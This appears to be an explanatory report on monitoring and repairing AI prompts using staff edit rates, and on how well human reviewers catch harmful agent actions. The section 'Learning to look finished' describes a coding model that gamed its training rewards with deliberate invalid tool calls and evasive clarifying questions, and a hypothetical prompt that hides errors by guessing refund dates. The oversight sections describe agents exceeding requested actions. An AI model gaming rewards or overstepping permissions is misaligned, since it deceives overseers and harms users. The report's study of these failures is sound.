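A prompt that was fine in March can be weak by June. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a prompt's weekly edit rate against its past average, with limits three standard errors above and below. For a prompt with a past rate of 20% and 100 reviewed outputs a week, the standard error is 4 points, so the limits are 8% and 32%. A rate of 27% one week and 16% the next calls for no action because both are within the limits.

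A result outside the limits needs a closer look. With 40 charts, a prompt will exceed its upper limit by chance alone about three times a year. A result below the lower limit also needs an explanation, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that falling disagreement with an agent may mean people have become more compliant.

If the true rate rises to 30%, the chart has roughly a one-in-three chance of showing it each week, so detection takes about three weeks on average. Detecting a rise to only 25% would take around 20 weeks. A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes sooner by adding up weekly differences. The retailer could choose a reference level of 22.5%, halfway between 20% and 25%. Each week it would subtract that level from the edit rate and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it became negative. At a true rate of 25%, the total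 grows by an average of 2.5 points a week. With an alarm set at 16 points, detection takes about seven weeks.

### Finding the cause

A high edit rate can have causes other than a weak prompt, including a change in how the company counts edits. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* separates real losses of quality from "measurement drift", in which results shift because the instructions to a judging model have changed. The retailer would have the same problem if it lowered its cutoff for counting a reply as edited from 10% to 5% and then compared the new rates with the old.

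A harder mix of tasks can also raise the edit rate. Suppose staff edit 10% of a prompt's replies to simple complaints and 40% of its replies to complex ones. If a third of complaints are complex, the overall rate is 20%. If a bad week for the carrier raises that share to two-thirds, the rate rises to 30%, although the prompt works as well as before on each kind of complaint. The retailer should compare rates within each kind, or recalculate both weeks as if they had the same mix. Differences between real tasks can be large. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 8.3% of the words in family practice notes and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat notes, and individual physicians differed even more.

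A new model version usually affects many prompts at once. If 25 of the retailer's 40 prompts get worse in the week of a model update, the update is the likely cause. If only one prompt gets worse, its wording may have suited the old model better, and it may need revising even though nobody has changed it. Running the old and new models on the same saved requests would help tell these cases apart.

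Rewording a prompt can't prevent edits caused by missing source data. The professional in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* kept 0% of the text in every pricing answer, because the AI system had left placeholders for a person to fill in. If the retailer's staff keep adding delivery dates to replies, the carrier's system may not be supplying them. Guo and colleagues report that adding context, such as a clinician's most recent assessment and plan, was associated with better drafts.

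Tags on the edits can narrow the search for weak prompts. Shahid and colleagues suggest grouping the edits by the company policy involved. If reviewers make many wording edits about one policy, the template may be unclear or the agent may have the wrong background text. If they replace many decisions, the policy may be ambiguous or facts about the case may be missing.

Sometimes only the people involved can explain a change. One Mayo Clinic alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Overrides of the alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews revealed that the clinic had ended universal masking around then, and that bedside nurses considered the alert outside their job. The recommended fix was to show the alert only to infection control staff.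 A retailer that shortened its returns period from 60 days to 30 without updating its prompts might see a similar jump in edits.

The best test of a prompt's wording is to run two versions side by side. The retailer would randomly assign each new case to the old or revised version, use the same model for both, and not tell reviewers which version produced the draft. Both versions would then get a similar mix of tasks, reviewers and missing data, so a difference in edit rates too large to be chance would come from the wording.

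Comparing a prompt's edit rate before and after a repair is less reliable, because unusually high rates tend to fall even without a repair. Prompt B had a rate of 35%, but the shrinkage estimate suggests it would average about 24% on its next outputs with no repair. Someone who rewrote B in the meantime could wrongly attribute that fall to the rewrite.

A side-by-side test needs more outputs than a comparison with a known average, because chance affects both rates. Each version needs about 330 outputs for an even chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% at three standard errors. Two standard errors are usually enough for a single planned comparison, which reduces the number to about 150 each. Collecting those 300 outputs would take the retailer 24 days at 12 or 13 reviews a day. It could finish sooner by sending reviewers extra outputs from both versions, as long as it chose them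 at random.

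## The case for repairing prompts and models from edits

A high edit rate suggests that a prompt is weak, and the edits often show what is wrong with it. Suppose staff reviewed 200 outputs from prompt A and edited 60, and in 36 of those they deleted a request for a photo the customer had already attached. That is 18% of the reviewed outputs. Prompt A produces about 250 replies a day, so about 45 of them ask for a photo needlessly. Staff review only 12 or 13 of the 250 and correct about two of the needless requests. The other 43 reach customers, but repairing the prompt could fix all 45.

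Supporters of this view agree on using edits to repair the system as well as to warn of problems, but they disagree about who should make the repairs. Some want a person to study the edits and write each repair, while others would let software infer the repair, either by rewriting the prompt or by retraining the model.

### Patient messages in New York

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, studied how 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system used AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message patients sent them through an online portal. Staff could start from the draft or write their own, and they chose the draft 19.4% of the time. As the health system refined the prompt, use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians.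 The study was observational, so part of the rise could reflect staff getting used to the tool.

The logs can also help identify what to change next. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so separate prompts might suit the two groups better than any single prompt.

Other problems had nothing to do with wording. Staff never replied to 80% of the messages for which the software wrote drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. If that 24-second difference fairly estimates the time saved, and staff use one draft in five, the average saving is about five seconds per draft shown. Staff could easily lose that much time glancing at the drafts they ignore. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages where they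 are likely to help.

### Tracing complaints to a line of the prompt

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, has a more formal process. Kiro's *Continuous Prompt Evaluation* describes using a language model to judge thousands of conversations between the agent and the company's own developers. The judge applies 15 standards, such as whether the agent finished the task and whether it verified a claim before making it. It marks a fault only when there is explicit evidence, such as a correction, a complaint or an abandoned task.

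Staff group the recurring complaints and trace each large group to an instruction in the prompt, or to a missing one. For example, they traced complaints about unfinished tasks to guidance that encouraged the agent to explain its plan instead of carrying it out. A person then writes a fix and states in advance what it should improve and what it might break.

Kiro tests the fixes on separate groups of developers. Software assigns each developer to a group using a code calculated from their identity, so the outcome of a conversation can't affect which prompt version the developer gets. Some groups get a single change, and another gets all of them, to check whether the changes interfere with each other. In one round, Kiro screened 27 candidate changes this way and revised or removed those that made results worse.

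In the first tests, the changes reduced faults by 32% in Kiro's command-line tool and by 20% in its code editor. On a newer model, they reduced faults by only 4%, which Kiro attributes to that model making fewer mistakes to begin with. The newer model had probably already stopped making many of the mistakes that the changes targeted, since a lower starting rate doesn't by itself make a percentage reduction smaller. Kiro now retests its prompts with every model upgrade, and it found that some of the largest gains came from deleting outdated instructions. Kiro reports these figures from its own internal use and gives no sample sizes.

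### Six steps for one prompt

The retailer could repair prompt A in six steps.

1. Group the edits by what staff changed. Tags make this easier. In an invented example from Shahid and colleagues, an editor at a marketing team tags each correction, and after two months 62% carry the tag "opener-rewritten".
2. Name the fault and find its source. Here the agent asks for photos it already has, because the prompt contains the line "Always ask for a photo of the damage before offering a refund."
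3. Change only that line, for example to "If the customer has not attached a photo of the damage, ask for one before offering a refund."
4. Test the new version on saved cases, including some in which the customer did not attach a photo and the agent should still ask.
5. Release it to a small, randomly chosen share of customers.
6. Compare the two versions on edit rate and on outcomes such as wrong refunds, then keep the change, revise it or return to the earlier prompt version.

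Step 4 needs cases of both kinds because a repair can cause the opposite fault. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The assistant often asked a clarifying question when it already had enough information to answer. The researchers revised the prompt and ran the old and new versions on 288 saved questions with two models.

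| Result on 288 questions | Claude Opus 4.8, old prompt | Claude Opus 4.8, new prompt | GPT-5.6, old prompt | GPT-5.6, new prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked a clarifying question, needed or not | 128 | 101 | 68 | 37 |
| Answered without asking a question it needed to ask | 4 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| Neither | 156 | 178 | 203 | 227 |

With the new prompt, the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions but more often failed to ask necessary ones. Jiang and colleagues leave experts to decide whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. For a retailer, an unnecessary question annoys a customer, but an assistant that doesn't ask a necessary one might send a refund to the wrong account.

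A fair comparison required running the old prompt twice, and the old-prompt figures come from the second run. With Claude Opus 4.8, the old prompt produced 145 clarifying questions on the first run and 128 on the second, with no changes in between. The new prompt produced 27 fewer questions than the second run, but comparing it with the first would have shown a drop of 44. Answers also changed in the control cases, so Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the new instruction caused the improvement or whether any rewording would have had a similar effect. They suggest testing a placebo prompt, reworded in a way that should make no difference.

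### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Writing repairs by hand takes skill and time, and a company could not do it separately for every user. In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed having a language model infer each user's preferences from their edits. In their general framework, PRELUDE, an agent drafts a text, the user edits it, and the agent tries to learn the preference behind the edit to reduce the total amount of editing over time.

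Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, leaves the model itself unchanged. For each new document it does the following:

1. It searches its history for the most similar past documents, either one or five of them.
2. It retrieves the preferences it inferred from those documents, such as "bullet points, brief", and has the model merge them into one description.
3. It adds that description to the prompt and generates a draft.
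4. After the user edits the draft, it checks the edit distance. If the edit is small, it saves the description it has just used. If the edit is large, it asks the model which preference would explain the change and saves the answer.

Without the exception for small edits, the model would have to explain edits that barely changed anything, and it would wrongly infer that the user had no preference when the draft had already satisfied the user's preference.

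Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played the user and had a preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER did not receive these preferences or the source of each document.

| Average edit distance per document | Summaries | Emails |
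| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 165 | 42 |
| Agent given the true preference | 33 | 9 |

These distances are in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Matching preferences to the kind of document mattered. A simpler method that inferred one preference from early edits and applied it to every later summary led to 35% more editing than no learning. The retailer might make the same mistake if it learned a cheerful tone from delivery updates and used it in replies to complaints.

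In a small human test, three people edited 20 summaries according to preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the agent that had the true preference.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment with simulated users and 30 real people. With simulated users, two learning methods beat no learning after a single round and then stopped improving. With real people, showing the model earlier edits as examples did not significantly improve results across ten summaries. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did reduce editing, but only eight people used that method, and all seemed to be mainly cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue and hesitated to call the method better.

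The inferred preferences were also sometimes too vague to act on. The model correctly noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record a target length, and later summaries were no shorter.

### When a correction becomes a rule

A model can also receive a clear preference and still ignore it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that people had given to coding agents, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. They then used 29 checks to test whether six models followed these preferences in later tasks. The models complied 31.6% of the time with no rules in the prompt and 55.0% with all of them. Giving them only the relevant rules made almost no difference. Compliance rose to 70.1% when software also checked the agent's work against the rules as it ran.

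Zhou and colleagues built a system that turns corrections into such rules automatically. It first determines whether a correction should last and where it applies, since "keep the old file for now" might concern only one task. It then compares the new rule with existing ones and, if possible, writes a check for violations. A separate model call tests the check on examples of compliance and violation before the system uses it. If an agent later breaks the rule, the system can block the action or request a revision, but unclear rules stay inactive.

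In tests with simulated users and new tasks, the system produced the fewest violations in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks. For GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, it reduced the violation rate from 100% to 39.2%, while the best alternative reduced it to 81.5%. The model's task scores barely changed.

Rules are riskier in a prompt that many people or tasks share. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that extracts concepts and skills from school curriculum documents. When a chapter failed an automatic check, an agent rewrote the prompt, and in most of the early runs it saved the new version for every later chapter. The mathematics prompt filled with material relevant only to particular chapters, such as Egyptian fractions. The researchers eventually cut it by hand from 1,544 words to 356 and limited each automatic rewrite to the run that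 needed it.

These were responses to failed checks rather than to people's edits, but the retailer could have the same problem. If a carrier lost a vanload of parcels on Monday, staff might add an apology about it to 30 replies. An automatic system that treated those edits as a lasting preference would keep adding the apology long after the incident.

### Software that rewrites the prompt

Prompt optimisers search for a better prompt by trying many revisions. GEPA is one of the main examples, and *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used it to help models find mistakes in medical records. GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of cases. A second model then proposes a revision based on the results, a score and written feedback. GEPA tests the revision and may add it to a pool of strong candidates. The pool can include prompts that do well on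 different cases, so later revisions can combine their strengths.

Reviewers' reasons for their edits could serve as the written feedback. A reason such as "The customer had already attached a photo" gives the second model more information than a score of 0. The company would still need a reliable way to score each revision.

Developers should use one set of cases to draft revisions, a second to choose between them, and a third to measure the final result. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) shows why, using mathematics problems with known answers. The optimiser SkillOpt raised accuracy from 78% to 84% on the problems used to select its revisions, but by only 0.4 percentage points on new problems. GEPA raised accuracy on the new problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, although in a single optimisation run. Prompt changes written by people gained two points, too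 few to rule out chance.

Average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. If a revision fixes 12 cases and breaks eight, the average shows only the net gain of four. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore lists the cases each revision fixes or breaks and gives the list to the optimiser. The optimiser changed an average of 4.3 of the prompt's five sections in the first round, when it had no such list, and 1.3 in later rounds. The list may not have caused the drop, because in a separate small test the second-round revisions were about as narrow without it.

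No kind of revision works for every task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed about 20,000 records of optimised prompts. Revisions that made prompts more complex were generally associated with worse results in mathematics, while those that set out steps were associated with better results in logical and sequential reasoning. Although these are only correlations, they give a company reason to test a revision separately on each kind of request.

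*SkillForge* (2026) applies automatic repair to technical support for cloud computing. It traces an agent's failures to faults in its written instructions and refines those instructions in a loop. It starts from material about the particular support service, and cites a benchmark of 86 tasks that suggests why this might help. Human-curated instructions raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while instructions the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit.

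### Three ways to train on one edit

A company can also use edits to retrain the model. Misra and colleagues point out that one edit contains three kinds of training signal. The edited text can serve as an example answer for the model to imitate. The draft and the edited text form a preference pair, with the edited text preferred. The edit distance between them is a penalty that the model should reduce.

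Let x be the request, y the draft, y′ the edited version and c the edit distance. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to text y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the original model gave it. The three methods minimise these quantities, averaged over all the logged edits:

- Model answer: −log π(y′|x)
- Preference pair: −log σ(β·[log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)) − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))])
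- Cost: (f(x, y) − c)², to train a predictor f of edit cost. A second stage then trains the model to write texts with a low predicted cost, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The first method increases the probability of the edited text, while the second increases that probability relative to the draft's.

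The first method works badly when people only partly repair a draft. If a worker corrects the refund date but leaves a confusing paragraph unchanged, the model learns to write that paragraph. More data can't fix this. Misra and colleagues show that the remaining error has a limit proportional to (1 − γ)·D, where γ is the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal answer in one edit, and D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one. The multiplier on D is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and rises to 0.8 when γ is 0.2.

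Preference pairs handle partial repairs better, because the edited text only has to improve on the draft. But the logs must cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write. A retailer whose logs contain only long, formal replies would have little evidence about how to write short, friendly ones.

The cost method can need less data when edit costs follow a simple pattern. It fails when the predictor is wrong about unfamiliar texts, because training then pushes the model towards texts that only seem to need little editing. Misra and colleagues analysed a cautious version that assumes the highest cost consistent with the data, but this version was too difficult to compute in general. They did not test the cost method in their experiments.

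Misra and colleagues did test the other two methods, using the tasks from PRELUDE. They trained a small Llama model on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails that another language model had edited. The simulated users were either "strong", correcting everything they disliked, or "weak", correcting only some of it. They also tried adding the first two losses together, and using a bandit, which chooses among several options while learning from the results.

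The bandit starts by trying each trained model once. After that, it picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost − α·√(log t/N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is the number of times it has used that model, and α controls how much it explores. Suppose α is 0.2 and 100 rounds have passed. Model 1 has an average cost of 0.30 over 80 uses, and model 2 has 0.33 over 20. Their values are about 0.25 and 0.23, so the bandit picks model 2, which has a worse average but much less evidence behind it.

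The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, over 200 test rounds. The column headings name the users who supplied the training edits. All the test users were strong.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Model answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
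| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, model answers helped much less with summaries when the training edits came from weak users. The bandit was not the best method in any column, but its largest gap from the best result was only about 0.16. The largest gap was practically the same for the two losses added together, 0.58 for model answers, and 0.87 for preference pairs. The bandit would therefore suit a company that doesn't know which kind of user it has.

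Some of the trained models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring edit distance, so the table leaves out a fault that users would have noticed. They leave a study with people for future work.

### Learning to look finished

The main objection to automatic repair is that a model trained to be edited less might learn to hide its faults. Suppose the retailer's agent has no refund date to give in 20% of its replies. One prompt version leaves a gap that staff fill in every time, which adds 20 percentage points to the edit rate. Another version guesses the date. If half the guesses are wrong and staff notice one wrong guess in five, they edit only 2% of replies to correct the date. An optimiser that minimised edits would choose the guessing version, although 8% of its replies would reach customers with a wrong date.

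If a company divides edit distance by the length of the reply, a model could also lower its score by padding replies with polite closing text that reviewers leave in.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar case in a commercial product. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a side-by-side test, the retrained model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

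But the model also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. It changed the scoring in both cases.

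Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, because they are trying to get something done and complain when the model fails. This is a good argument, but only for faults that users can notice. A programmer will soon find out that a tool call did nothing, but a support worker may never learn that a refund arrived three days late.

Held-out tests can catch some of the faults that users miss, but the correct answers must come from a source other than the edits. If the retailer checked refund dates against the replies its staff had sent, it would count any errors the staff missed as correct. It should check the dates against the payment system's records, using cases that were not used to write or choose the repair. The tests should also track useful behaviour that could become less common as edits decrease, such as the agent admitting that it lacks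 a date.

Jiang and colleagues used this kind of test when they revised the rules and instructions used to diagnose their assistant's failures. They had experts label 150 answers and hid 52 from whoever was designing the changes. Each proposal had to list in advance the cases it should fix and those it should leave alone. They accepted three proposals and rejected nine. Agreement with the experts on the hidden cases rose from 35 to 40 out of 52, a modest gain on a small set.

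A person can also approve each change before release. Jiang and colleagues require this for every change that would affect users, and had not yet deployed any of the repairs to the assistant that they had tested. Approval works best for prompts, because a supervisor can read a new line and consider how it would affect a customer without a photo. Nobody can review a retrained model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the same way. The supervisor would have to rely on test results and sample outputs, and might overlook the same faults that staff missed when editing the drafts.

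## Do human reviewers catch harmful actions?

The retailer example has so far assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see. If the true figure is much lower, an approval gate offers little protection and the case for an automated reviewer is stronger. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or the prompts for shell commands.

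A reviewer could read carefully and still approve 97% of actions if nearly all of them were harmless, although Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. The retailer's staff review 517 flagged actions a day, 18 of them harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 96.5%. A reviewer who refuses 16 of the 517 approves 97%. If all 16 are harmful, the reviewer has caught 89% of the harmful actions in the queue. A reviewer who picked the 16 at random would catch a harmful action only about every other day.

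The 39% figure suggests that users still read some of what Claude asks them to approve. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan, because a user can also reject a safe plan that changes too many files or misses the point of the request. Measuring a catch rate requires approval requests whose right answer is already known.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

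The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following split:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding a similar tester as a second check behind auto mode would therefore raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, unless the tester paid closer attention when reviewing fewer requests.

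Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in their sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early in their sessions.

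The study's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A tester who recognised the danger but assumed nothing in a test environment mattered would count as having missed it. People guarding their own work would probably do better. However, the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have made them more likely to refuse.

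Anthropic also sells auto mode, the product that did better in this study. The vendor recorded the decisions, which guards against bias in the count but not in the choice of commands or the design of the test. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate from this study for either auto mode or the human reviewers, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't reach 89% that way, because its false-alarm rate was low in Anthropic's March tests. The gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but the study can't show how large it would be among people protecting their own files.

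### Higher catch rates in independent studies

Two experiments from outside the company found that people caught much more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

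Some of the seven actions were hardly dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven of them let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the share of actions blocked to 68%.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a limit the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action, as in a conventional approval prompt, caught 45% of the violations.

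Several differences could explain why these rates are so much higher than 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and both studies were short. Harmful requests were also far more common, at seven in 18 and one in two, so people had good reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how often violations occur. Harmful actions are rarer in the retailer's queue, at one in 29, which is closer to the rate in Anthropic's test. If the retailer's staff caught 13.6% of them instead of 80%, they would stop two or three of the 18 harmful actions each day, not 14.

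### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions avoids the artificial setting. It used only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

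The rate of serious unrequested harm, defined as sessions with a severity of 7 or more, was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But users chose their own mode, and their reasons for choosing it could explain the gap. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly found, through interviews and a survey, that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they have.

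If many users behave like that engineer, manual sessions will more often involve dangerous work than auto mode sessions. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of the others, regardless of who reviews them. If 60% of manual sessions and 15% of auto mode sessions touch live systems, the overall rates will be 6.4% and 2.4%. Those rates would nearly match Anthropic's result, even though both reviewers are equally good in this example.

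Auto mode sessions may differ in their users as well as their work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's own measurements suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Auto mode sessions may therefore show less harm partly because watchful users stopped some of it.

Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it had prevented nothing. Randomly assigning the mode for each new session, and grading all sessions or a random sample, would remove most of these doubts. Without those changes, the comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study, even though it uses real work.

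### Automation bias in medicine and aviation

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces a related problem to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

Medicine has the clearest numbers, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

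| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The study used no real AI system, and its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which is a severe test, so the percentages do not carry over directly to hospitals or refunds. The mistake probably arises in the same way in those settings, though. A supervisor who reads "refund $45, lamp arrived broken" before opening the customer's photo is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees the suggested rating with the image.

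Other experiments found smaller effects. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Warnings may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

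Fatigue is a separate problem from automation bias, which affects even people who are fresh. The performance of the mammogram readers on whom Zhang and colleagues based one simulation fell much less sharply (from 78% to 66%) than that of Anthropic's testers. This may be because reading films is a radiologist's main task, while permission prompts interrupt a programmer's work.

People supervising agents also tend to miss faults that give no outward sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to complete programming tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect, which none of the available checks caught. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, typically because they had run general checks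 that could not have revealed the fault. A refund to the wrong account is also a silent defect, since it looks like any other refund.

The lowest detection rate comes from people who had no reason to expect trouble. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. However, the participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to approve individual actions.

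Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They also focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

### Fewer requests

Yan's experiment tested whether asking reviewers less often, to reduce fatigue, helps them block more of the actions that go too far, and there was no sign of an improvement. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed everything. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

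Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole simulated day, too little time for fatigue to set in. Fewer requests might help more in an eight-hour shift, as Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer suggests. But Anthropic's figures imply that the benefit is limited. If every tester had done as well as those early in their sessions, the catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%.

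How a company reduces the number of requests also matters. In Yan's third group, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the reason for their leniency is unclear. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who set their own rules will enforce them carefully.

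Better timing might also improve human review. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared well-timed confirmations during a task with a single check at the end. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the confirmations during the task, which also reduced task time by 13.5%. The study did not measure whether people caught more harmful actions.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time spent on each item. If the load exceeds the limit, they say, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers. This advice is sensible, but they do not test it or suggest a specific limit.

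### Plans instead of steps

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, so it seems sensible to ask for approval of the plan rather than each action. If a carrier loses a van, for example, a supervisor could review one proposal to refund all 200 affected customers instead of 200 separate requests.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites, with 48 participants. When people supervised by reviewing the agent's plans, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to correct a problematic action once it appeared on the screen did not improve as much.

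A sound plan can also make people check the agent's actions less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the van example, the supervisor might rightly approve the refunds, and the agent might then send some to the wrong accounts. A fixed rule would still have to compare the account numbers for each payment.

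### Better evidence on screen

Reviewers can't recognise a dangerous action if the danger isn't visible in the approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

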